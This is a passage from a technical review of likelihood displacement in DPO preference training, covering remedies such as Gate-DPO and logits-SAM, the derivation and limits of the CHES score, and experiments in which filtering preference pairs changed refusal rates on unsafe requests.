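| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, as expected after training on worse answers. Its advantage appeared only after DPO, as the squeezing account predicts. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate outputs, such as endlessly repeated phrases, from the comparisons. They saw fewer of these with extended SFT, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

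Besides changing the probability of the rejected responses, extended SFT doubles the number of responses the model trains on during SFT and gives DPO a different reference model. Training the baseline on an equal number of other plausible responses would show whether the effect depends on using the rejected ones.

Mouiche and Bahi tested extended SFT on Pythia-410M with 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs, alongside several other remedies. They measured changes in log-probability from the start of DPO:

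| Method | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Here extended SFT did not reduce the drop in the preferred responses' probability, although the drop for unrelated text was about a quarter smaller. This conflicts with Ren and Sutherland's result for Qwen1.5-1.8B, where the probability of the preferred responses also fell more slowly. The two experiments used different models, which may explain the disagreement.

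Mouiche and Bahi's numbers for extended SFT are also inconsistent. They report a fall of 23.3 for the rejected responses and 12.2 for the preferred ones, which implies a margin of 11.1, not the 8.9 they give. Their figures for the other methods are consistent. Whichever number is wrong, the preferred responses fell by at least 12.

If the result holds, squeezing explains part of the drop in the probability of unrelated text on Pythia-410M, but little of the drop for preferred responses. Extended SFT makes rejected responses likely before preference training, which should have weakened squeezing's effect on both. But it does not make preferred and rejected responses less alike, so the alignment between their gradients could still lower the probability of the preferred ones.

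### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Gate-DPO, which weakens the downward push on rejected responses that are already unlikely, reversed the decline in the probability of preferred responses and nearly stopped the decline for unrelated text. This is what we would expect if pushing down unlikely responses caused both declines.

The IPO results make that conclusion less certain. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that targets a fixed margin, 5 in these runs, and ignores how unlikely the rejected response is, yet it still prevented most of the fall in the preferred responses' log-probability. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin, where their preferred responses differed by only 2.1 in log-probability, compared with 13.1 between DPO and Gate-DPO. Much of Gate-DPO's advantage over DPO may therefore come from limiting the margin in general. The gate's more specific benefit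 is that it protects unrelated text, whose log-probability fell by 1.4 with Gate-DPO and by 7.8 with IPO.

Cal-DPO is less informative about the cause because raising the preferred response's probability is part of its objective. It adds a penalty that pulls the preferred response's log-probability towards a rise of 5 and the rejected response's towards a fall of 5.

Weakening the push on rejected responses helped even when those responses were not especially unlikely. In a separate set of runs, raising the gate's threshold so that it also weakened the push on likelier responses increased the gain for preferred responses from 3.5 at the default threshold of 0.10 to 5.1 at 0.15 and 5.8 at 0.20. If only very unlikely responses caused harm, raising the threshold should soon have stopped helping.

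Those runs also show that the size of the effect is uncertain. Standard DPO lowered the preferred responses by 4.8 in those runs and by 11.9 in the main experiment, although both used the same model, dataset and amount of training. The gate reversed the fall in both cases, but its advantage was 8.3 in one and 13.1 in the other.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar weight several months before Gate-DPO, for models that process both images and text. The weight shrinks towards zero as the average log-probability of the rejected tokens drops below a chosen floor. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely image captions match human ones, compared with 136.9 for DPO. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, it scored 89.6, compared with 84.9 for DPO, which was no better than the model before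 finetuning.

This extends the remedy to a much larger model, but it is only indirect evidence about squeezing. The method also changes the SFT stage and draws most rejected responses from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues report that, in their ablations, the gains came mainly from the weight. They describe the new SFT stage as keeping rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but their formula penalizes the model when those responses are too likely. Their SFT stage therefore does not support Ren and Sutherland's idea of first raising the probability of rejected responses.

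### Training for flat regions of the loss

Luo and colleagues changed the optimizer to slow the growth of residuals in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. Their version, logits-SAM, changes only the output layer's weights to find this point and adds 2–3% to training time.

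On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM made the preferred responses more likely, slowed the fall in probability of the rejected ones and kept the most likely responses from gaining probability, as one would expect if squeezing were weaker. GPT-5-mini also judged Pythia-2.8B's answers to be better. On HH-RLHF, the win rate rose from 56.4% to 60.5% against the preferred responses and from 70.5% to 72.3% against the SFT model. The second gain depends on the method's settings, since two other settings lowered that rate to 69.5% and 68.5%. For Mistral-7B, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0% to 23.1%.

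They also trained Gemma-2B-IT on its own responses to prefer refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal rate on test prompts was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. These rates are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts, in which case adding logits-SAM to DPO produced only three more refusals. Filtering out similar pairs raised the refusal rate further.

SAM may have improved the answers by helping the model generalize, rather than by reducing squeezing. It also improves ordinary supervised learning, where training does not directly lower the probability of any response, and in the Mistral run it lowered the loss on held-out pairs. The probability curves are therefore more relevant to the mechanism than the win rates.

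### Likelihood and answer quality

Most of these remedies aim to keep the preferred response likely. Whether this makes a model's answers better is a separate question, and the results in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* suggest that it often doesn't. The paper compares DPO with two methods that directly protect the preferred response: DPO with an added SFT loss, and DPOP, which penalizes a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. It also tests N-DPO, the version with the penalty on changes in total probability. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

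| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO with SFT loss | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

Both methods that protect the preferred response did worse than DPO on all three models, and the SFT loss ruined Llama's answers. However, adding the SFT loss to DPO raised Mistral's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.9 points over the original model, while DPO alone lowered it by 2.8. A similar term also raised accuracy in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

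These differences probably arise because the preferred response is only one of many good answers to an open-ended prompt. Its exact wording can become much less likely while probability shifts to answers that are just as good, which Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. In mathematics, a solution has to reach the right result, so probability that leaves correct solutions can more easily go to wrong ones.

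Mouiche and Bahi's comparison of answers adds little to this evidence. Gate-DPO and the other gated methods won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons in each of the 32 combinations of judge, model and method. But every combination used the same 30 prompts, and chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 9 percentage points with so few prompts. The judges also had to choose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer, not the better-written one. In one case judged by GPT-5.4, a fluent but off-topic Gate-DPO answer lost to a DPO answer that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

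### What the negative half does over a whole run

The squeezing effect describes a single negative step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, argue that extending it to a full DPO run can be misleading, because positive and negative steps constantly interact during the run. To separate the effects of the two, they collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether the positive and negative halves of the DPO gradient would each make those answers more or less likely. The calculation is a first-order approximation, but it closely matched the actual effect of single steps.

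With Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the result depended on the source of the prompts. For held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative half had no clear effect in that direction. For HH-RLHF prompts, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

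The UltraFeedback result is hard to explain if squeezing largely determines what the model ends up writing. The final answers consist of the model's most likely tokens, so squeezing should have made them more likely. But the test has two weaknesses. The tokens the final model favors may not have been the most likely ones at an earlier checkpoint, and the answers may share words with the rejected responses, whose probability the negative half lowers directly. In models trained with negative steps alone, those steps consistently moved the model towards its final answers, as squeezing predicts.

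Wang and colleagues then removed the half that was working against the final answers on HH-RLHF prompts, which was the negative half early in training and the positive half late. Either removal lowered the win rate. The negative half therefore seems useful even when it does not steer the model towards particular answers. They suggest that it keeps the model from following the positive half too closely early on, and that its later effect on unfamiliar prompts may help DPO generalize.

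Their improved method therefore starts with the positive half and gradually shifts the weight to the negative half. Averaged over three training runs per model, its win rate was higher than DPO's on Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B. The method's schedule is nearly the opposite of Gate-DPO's, which weakens the negative half as training makes the rejected responses less likely. However, Gate-DPO is mainly meant to preserve probabilities, while Wang and colleagues tested the quality of answers. If their result holds more widely, reducing squeezing late in training could also remove something useful.

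### Larger models and shorter training

The measurements of greedy tokens come from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Ren and Sutherland found the same trends across the sizes they tested, but results vary more among larger models. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiments on HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the preferred responses by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised them by 1.1 in LLaMA-7B.

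LLaMA-7B's apparent resistance to squeezing may well reflect how little DPO changed the model. On HH-RLHF, its rejected responses fell by only 0.9, so the margin grew by about 0.8, compared with 14.5 for Pythia-410M. A longer run or a higher learning rate might well have produced a larger fall in the preferred responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed displacement after one epoch on UltraFeedback, so the effect can occur in models of this size.

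The small-model experiments also repeated the same 5,000 pairs for several epochs, which should make squeezing especially strong. In a single pass over a larger dataset, training directly lowers the probability of each rejected response only once, so squeezing has to build up through updates on other pairs with similar contexts.

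## Embedding similarity and the CHES score

Squeezing cancels when both responses are single tokens, so it cannot explain why the preferred token sometimes loses nearly all its probability even then. Razin and colleagues traced the loss to the hidden embedding, which training also changes and which affects every token's logit. They extended the analysis to longer responses and derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which predicts how much displacement a preference pair causes.

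### One prompt and two tokens

The experiment used 1,000 prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking whether the model would say a certain statement. The statements concern whether the end justifies the means. Razin and colleagues first finetuned the models for one epoch on one-word answers. If a statement endorsed the idea that the end justifies the means, they picked the answer at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Otherwise, they picked from words such as "Yes" and "Sure". They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token.

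They tried ten prompts for each model and pair of tokens and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so unstable training cannot explain the results. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the remaining runs:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | With SFT | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
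| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

Tajwar and colleagues had linked displacement to limited model capacity and to large numbers of training examples, and Rafailov and colleagues to SFT. None of these conditions is necessary, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example without SFT still showed large drops in the probability of the preferred response.

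Many of the drops were temporary, however. The higher number in each cell need not be the probability at the start of DPO. With SFT, the preferred token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start in four of the six rows, by as much as 0.86 for "Sure" in Llama-3-8B. Without SFT, "Sure" in Llama-3-8B lost nearly all its probability, mostly to " certain" (with a leading space), but had regained it by step 100. These cases don't count as displacement under the definition for a single pair, which compares the model before and after training. They still need an explanation, because with a fixed hidden embedding the preferred token would never lose probability, even briefly. This is also true with the adaptive optimizer used here, which rescales each parameter's step, because the gradient still raises only the preferred token's logit and lowers only the rejected token's.

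The shift towards the opposite answer was also temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" after SFT, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average by step 5, in all eight stable runs. By step 25, " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and by step 100 " no" and " No" shared nearly all of the gains. Without SFT, no opposite token was among the largest gainers for this model and pair. With IPO in place of DPO, the same shift appeared, and "Yes" gained 0.50 by step 25.

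### Training the hidden embedding directly

To explain these shifts, Razin and colleagues used a simplified model of a language model, called the unconstrained features model. In this model, each context has its own hidden embedding $h$, which training adjusts directly, along with the unembeddings. Changing one context's embedding therefore does not affect the others, whereas in a real network all contexts share the layers that compute their embeddings.

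Let $W_v$ be the unembedding of token $v$, so that its logit is $\langle W_v, h\rangle$. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_h \log \pi(v \mid x) = W_v - \bar W, \qquad \bar W = \sum_u p_u W_u.$$

The average unembedding $\bar W$ cancels in the DPO update, since both tokens follow the same prompt. A small step therefore moves the embedding along the difference between the two unembeddings, and the logit of every token changes according to how well its own unembedding aligns with that difference:

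$$\delta h = \eta c\,(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}), \qquad \delta z_v = \eta c\,\langle W_v,\, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

Suppose the unembeddings stay fixed and those of "No", "Never" and "Yes" differ only in their first coordinate, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. With $\eta c = 1$, the logits change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, as it should under DPO, but "No" loses probability to "Yes". If "No" starts at 0.85, "Never" at 0.05 and "Yes" at 0.10, one step changes these probabilities to about 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46.

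We can think of the first coordinate as measuring how affirmative a word is. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also means moving towards "Yes".

Whether "No" becomes less likely in this example depends on the probabilities of the other two tokens. For a small step, its log-probability changes in proportion to $p_{\text{Never}} - 2p_{\text{Yes}}$, so it falls when "Yes" is more than half as likely as "Never". If "Yes" starts at 0.01 and "Never" at 0.05, "No" rises at first. But every step makes "Never" less likely and "Yes" more likely, so "No" eventually starts to fall. This resembles the runs in which the preferred token rose before it fell.

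The example cannot reproduce the late-training recoveries in the preferred tokens' probabilities. As long as the unembeddings stay fixed, the embedding moves in a straight line. A token's log-probability is concave along that line, so once it falls, it can't rise again. Something else must have caused the recoveries, and changes to the unembeddings are one possibility.

### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 describes the rate at which the preferred token's log-probability changes when the model trains in very small steps on one pair of single tokens. The rate is more negative the larger this sum is:

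$$\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y^+,\,y^-} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The inner product of the two unembeddings reflects the tendency of similar tokens to lower each other's probability. The sum over $z$ covers the tokens outside the pair and is large when the unembeddings of likely tokens align with the direction in which the embedding moves.

The exact version of the theorem also includes the terms that raise the preferred token. Collecting all of them gives

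$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) = c\,\Big[\langle W_{y^+} - \bar W,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + (1 - p^+ + p^-)\,\lVert h\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of the two tokens. The part with $\lVert h\rVert^2$ comes from updating the unembeddings. It is never negative, so it works against displacement. With starting probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, moving the embedding contributes −0.15 in the example and updating the unembeddings contributes $0.20\,\lVert h\rVert^2$. "No" then loses probability only if $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is below 0.75.

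We cannot tell from the simplified model which of the two effects is stronger in a real network. In a real network, a step changes the embedding by $\eta c\,JJ^\top(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the parameters of all the layers below. The simplified model replaces $JJ^\top$ with the identity matrix, but the real matrix can stretch the step or change its direction. The drops in the Persona experiment are the evidence that moving the embedding can outweigh updating the unembeddings.

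The inner product $\langle W_{y^+}, W_{y^-}\rangle$ is also a poor measure of similarity on its own, because adding the same vector to every unembedding changes it without changing any probability or the full rate. If we add 2 to every first coordinate in the example, they become 1 for "No", 0 for "Never" and 3 for "Yes". The first coordinates of "No" and "Never" then contribute 0 to the inner product instead of 2, but "No" still loses to "Yes" exactly as before.

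Theorem 2 covers the tokens outside the pair. For each such token $z$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z \mid x) = c\,\big[\langle W_z,\, W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + \text{a term that is the same for all } z\big].$$

The tokens that align best with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ therefore gain the most in log-probability. A well-aligned token can start with almost no probability and still overtake the others later. This could explain why OLMo-1B first moved to "Yes" and then to " no".

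Razin and colleagues use this result to explain why words with the opposite meaning gain. They split $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$ into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every model and pair. When "No" was preferred over "Never", the parallel and perpendicular lengths were 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B. Since unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, much of the update has little to do with the meaning of "No".

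This allows unrelated tokens to gain probability, but it doesn't explain why "Yes" in particular does. By this measure, the update in Gemma-2B was almost entirely unrelated to "No", yet OLMo-1B shifted much more strongly to "Yes". A more direct test would compare how well the unembeddings of "Yes" and other tokens align with $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$.

The same approach shows how other prompts affect the preferred token. In the simplified model, each prompt has its own embedding, so prompts influence each other only through the unembeddings. For single-token responses, a pair with prompt $\tilde x$ changes the log-probability of $y^+$ after prompt $x$ in proportion to $\alpha\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$, where

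$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+ \mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All inner products between prompt embeddings in the Persona data were positive, so the sign of the influence depends on $\alpha$.

Suppose "No" is preferred after $x$ and has probability 0.5 there. If another pair prefers "Yes" (probability 0.1 after $x$) to "No", then $\alpha$ is −0.6. If the other pair instead prefers "Sure" (0.04) to "Maybe" (0.01), then $\alpha$ is −0.03. A single contradictory pair lowers the preferred token's probability far more, but pairs with entirely different tokens can also lower it, and a dataset may contain many of them.

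### From single tokens to whole responses

Once two longer responses diverge, each context in the preferred response has its own embedding, which moves only to make that response more likely. The updates that make the rejected response less likely affect these contexts only through the shared unembeddings. The embedding and unembeddings therefore reverse their roles from the single-token case, where moving the embedding lowered the preferred response's probability and updating the unembeddings opposed the drop.

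Theorem 3 describes this effect. Let $h_k^+$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, $r_k^+$ the residual for that token, and $h_l^-$ and $r_l^-$ the same quantities for the rejected response. Besides the effect at the first token, the preferred response's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k,l} \alpha^-_{kl}\,\langle h_k^+, h_l^-\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{kk'}\,\langle h_k^+, h_{k'}^+\rangle$$

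The coefficients are inner products of residuals:

$$\alpha^-_{kl} = \langle r_k^+, r_l^-\rangle, \qquad \alpha^+_{kk'} = \langle r_k^+, r_{k'}^+\rangle.$$

They lie between −2 and 2, because no residual is longer than $\sqrt 2$.

The expression is the output layer's contribution to $g^+\!\cdot g^- - \lVert g^+\rVert^2$, whose sign determines whether a small step lowers the preferred response's probability. The gradient with respect to the unembeddings is a sum of outer products of residuals and hidden embeddings, so each term in the inner product of two such gradients is an inner product of residuals multiplied by an inner product of embeddings.

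On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets. Razin and colleagues therefore set all of them to one. The double sums then collapse into products of summed embeddings, which gives the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_l h_l^- \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

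Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates and those of the preferred response sum to (3, 0). If the embeddings of the rejected response sum to (4, 1), the score is $12 - 9 = 3$. If they sum to (1, 3), the score is $3 - 9 = -6$. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts more displacement for the first pair.

The score compares how far the two sums extend in the direction of the preferred sum. In the example, this direction is the first coordinate, where 4 is more than 3 and 1 is less. The score isn't a similarity in the usual sense, because two identical sums give zero, and if both are (3, 0), doubling the rejected one raises the score to 9. Swapping the responses also changes the score. With (4, 1) as the preferred sum and (3, 0) as the rejected one, it is $12 - 17 = -5$.

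Using sums makes the score quick to compute. For responses of 300 and 400 tokens, the part of Theorem 3 that links preferred and rejected tokens has 120,000 terms, each with its own coefficient. CHES needs only one summed vector per response, which the model can produce in a single forward pass. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a computing time of about 50 minutes for UltraFeedback on eight H100 GPUs.

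### What the score leaves out

Setting the coefficients to one removes the model's confidence from the calculation. For example, two contexts may share a target token and a single rival that holds the rest of the probability. If the target has probability 0.99 in both contexts, the coefficient is 0.0002. If it has probability 0.1 in both, the coefficient is 1.62, about 8,000 times as large. CHES weights the two cases equally, although the confident predictions contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

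CHES also drops the sign of the coefficients. Suppose that a preferred and a rejected solution reach similar contexts, and the model gives "3" and "4" a probability of 0.5 each in both. If the preferred solution continues with "3" and the rejected one with "4", the residuals point in opposite directions and the coefficient is −0.5. Pushing down "4" in the rejected solution then raises the probability of "3" in the preferred one. If both continue with "3", the coefficient is +0.5, and pushing down "3" in the rejected solution lowers its probability in the preferred one too. Both cases contribute the same amount to CHES.

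CHES also can't distinguish between the preference pairs in the experiment that motivated the theory. For single-token responses, both sums consist of the prompt's embedding alone, so the score is zero for every pair, whether the tokens are "Yes" and "No" or "No" and "Never". The score is also zero whenever two responses differ only in their last token, because the sums include only the contexts before each token. The score leaves out the alignment of the unembeddings, which Theorem 1 covers.

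A CHES score of zero is not a meaningful threshold, unlike a gradient inner product of zero. CHES omits the coefficients and the gradients of all layers below the output, so the preferred response in a pair with a positive score may still gain probability. It is better to use the score to rank pairs, as Razin and colleagues do. In their tests, pairs with higher scores showed more displacement, and they infer from this that the simplification keeps the important part of the theory.

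Other work on the same simplified model keeps the coefficients. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) extends Theorem 3 to GRPO, where each question has a group of correct and incorrect responses. Its score weights each inner product between embeddings by the similarity of the two residuals. Ren uses the same weighted inner product in his thesis to estimate how strongly a token in one response affects a token in another. Keeping the coefficients makes it possible to find the most harmful tokens, which a single score for the whole pair cannot identify.

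None of these scores indicates which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for the change in any other response's probability, which depends on how that response's embeddings align with those of the preferred and rejected responses. But the formula's coefficients can have either sign, and they found it hard to predict which sign is typical. So for whole responses, the theory has no simple counterpart to Theorem 2's ranking of tokens, and a high CHES score does not indicate whether displacement will be benign or catastrophic.

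### Longer rejected responses

The CHES score depends heavily on the lengths of the two responses. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so almost every extra token in the rejected response raises the score.

If all the inner products had the same positive value $a$, the embeddings would carry no information about the pair, and the score would depend only on the numbers of tokens $n^+$ and $n^-$:

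$$\text{CHES} = a\,n^+\,(n^- - n^+)$$

A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score $10{,}000a$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be $-20{,}000a$.

Real pairs follow this pattern. One of the ten highest-scoring UltraFeedback pairs for Gemma-2B consists of two tutorials on braiding hair, a preferred one of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. One of the ten lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B responds to a request for a crab bisque recipe, with a preferred response of 508 tokens and a rejected one of 16.

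Some of this dependence on length is justified, because a longer rejected response contributes more tokens to the negative gradient and so can lower the preferred response's probability further. But CHES gives every token the same weight, including those the model already predicts with near certainty, so it probably overstates the effect of length.

The dependence on length causes a practical problem when developers use the score to select training data. Keeping only the pairs with the lowest scores would favor those whose preferred response is much longer, and DPO could then teach the model to write long answers. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version when they filtered safety data:

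$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \frac{1}{n^+ n^-}\Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_l h_l^- \Big\rangle - \frac{1}{(n^+)^2}\Big\lVert \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\rVert^2$$

This is the same calculation with average embeddings in place of sums. If all inner products are equal, it gives zero for any lengths.

Normalization can reverse the order of two pairs. Suppose the preferred response with the sum (3, 0) has three tokens, so its average embedding is (1, 0). If the rejected response with the sum (4, 1) has ten tokens, its average is (0.4, 0.1) and the pair's normalized score is −0.6. If the rejected response with the sum (1, 3) has two tokens, its average is (0.5, 1.5) and the pair's normalized score is −0.5. The second pair, which had the lower CHES score, now has the higher normalized score.

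The normalized score does not follow from Theorem 3, which adds up the effects of all the tokens because it concerns the log-probability of the whole response. The original score is closer to the theory when predicting how far that log-probability will fall, but the normalized score is safer for choosing which pairs to keep.

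## Tests of the CHES score on preference data

If the CHES score captures a cause of displacement, preferred responses should lose more probability when a model trains on high-scoring pairs than on low-scoring ones. Razin and colleagues tested this on two general preference datasets. They then used the length-normalized score to filter safety data, where displacement had clearly caused harm.

### Ranking pairs by their score

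Razin and colleagues took a random sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 9,691 AlpacaFarm pairs with human judgments, and removed any pairs with empty texts or very long prompts. They computed the CHES score of each remaining pair using the model they were about to train, then formed five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They ran DPO on each subset separately for one epoch and recorded how the average log-probability of its preferred responses changed.

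On UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets matched the prediction exactly. The higher a subset's CHES scores, the less the probability of its preferred responses rose, or the more it fell. The probability rose in the lowest-scoring subset and fell sharply in the highest-scoring one. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, where the tests included OLMo-1B as well as Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and they were also similar when IPO replaced DPO. Multiplying the learning rate by five or halving it did not change the pattern.

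With 512 pairs in batches of 32, each run took only 16 updates, and each pair contributed to only one of them. Much of the change in a preferred response's probability may therefore come from the other pairs in its subset, which have similar scores. The experiment shows that CHES can separate harmful groups of pairs from harmless ones, but it does not test how well the score predicts the fall for an individual pair. Razin and colleagues also computed the scores only once, before training. Because the hidden embeddings change as the model learns, the scores may become less accurate in longer runs.

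Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. The first was edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one response into the other, normalized for length. Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with a low edit distance cause displacement. The second was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. In almost every subset formed with these measures, the preferred responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small. Ordinary UltraFeedback pairs thus caused little displacement in such short runs. The harmful pairs were concentrated at the top of the CHES ranking, while the other two measures spread them across the subsets.

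The result for edit distance may not carry over to other data. UltraFeedback responses often come from different models, which rarely write nearly identical answers. Few of its pairs, then, probably resemble the case Pal and colleagues analyzed, in which the responses differ by a single token. Pairs of mathematical solutions that differ in one number would test their idea more directly.

A more important gap is that the tests do not compare the CHES score with length. The score depends heavily on the lengths of the two responses, and neither rival measure reflects the difference in length. Length also affects the outcome directly, because the long preferred responses in the lowest-scoring subset have more tokens that can gain probability. Ranking pairs by $n^+(n^- - n^+)$, which gives the CHES order when all inner products are equal, would show how much the embeddings add beyond length.

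### Training models to refuse unsafe requests

The second experiment used SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse. Razin and colleagues split 435 of its prompts into about 370 for training and 65 for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to choose between responses with the same label.

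Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. One epoch of DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Each model generated the responses it was trained on, so on-policy data does not prevent catastrophic displacement.

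Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. DPO on this set raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering. They had tried three weights for the SFT term and chosen the one with the highest refusal rate, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. For comparison, they also trained on refusals and non-refusals written by a range of other models and labeled by people.

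The log-probabilities of the preferred responses tell a different story from the refusal rates. The table gives their average change over the training set:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on responses from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

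Filtering reduced the fall by 23% for Gemma and 42% for Llama, but it did not stop displacement. Adding the SFT term did stop it, but increased refusals less than filtering did. With IPO, filtering also reduced the fall in the preferred responses without stopping it, from 73.4 to 45.9 for Gemma and from 65.9 to 29.2 for Llama. Filtering therefore probably helped mainly by changing where the probability went, since displacement is benign if a model loses one particular refusal but gains others.

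The kinds of pairs the filter removed support this reading. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, while pairs with two responses of the same kind tended to score high. When both responses are refusals, DPO lowers the probability of one, which can also lower the probability of wording that all refusals share. When only the rejected response complies with the request, lowering its probability discourages compliance.

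Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals. Both kinds caused displacement and lowered refusal rates as much as the full dataset did. The result for two refusals is more informative, because in the non-refusal pairs the preferred response complies with an unsafe request, so we would expect fewer refusals even if DPO worked as intended. The non-refusal pairs also put the SFT term at a disadvantage, because it directly rewards the model for complying.

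### How much the filter itself contributes

Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than one batch of 32, so one epoch takes a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Part of the benefit could therefore come from training less. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would test this. The existing results suggest that less training isn't the whole explanation, because the filtered runs raised refusal rates rather than leaving them unchanged. Also, pairs with two non-refusals made up less than 30% of the data, yet training on them alone still lowered refusal rates.

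The filter continued to work when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, or about 55. When they kept more, refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. A developer would therefore have to discard at least 85% of the data in this setting, but most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals and so provided little information about when to refuse.

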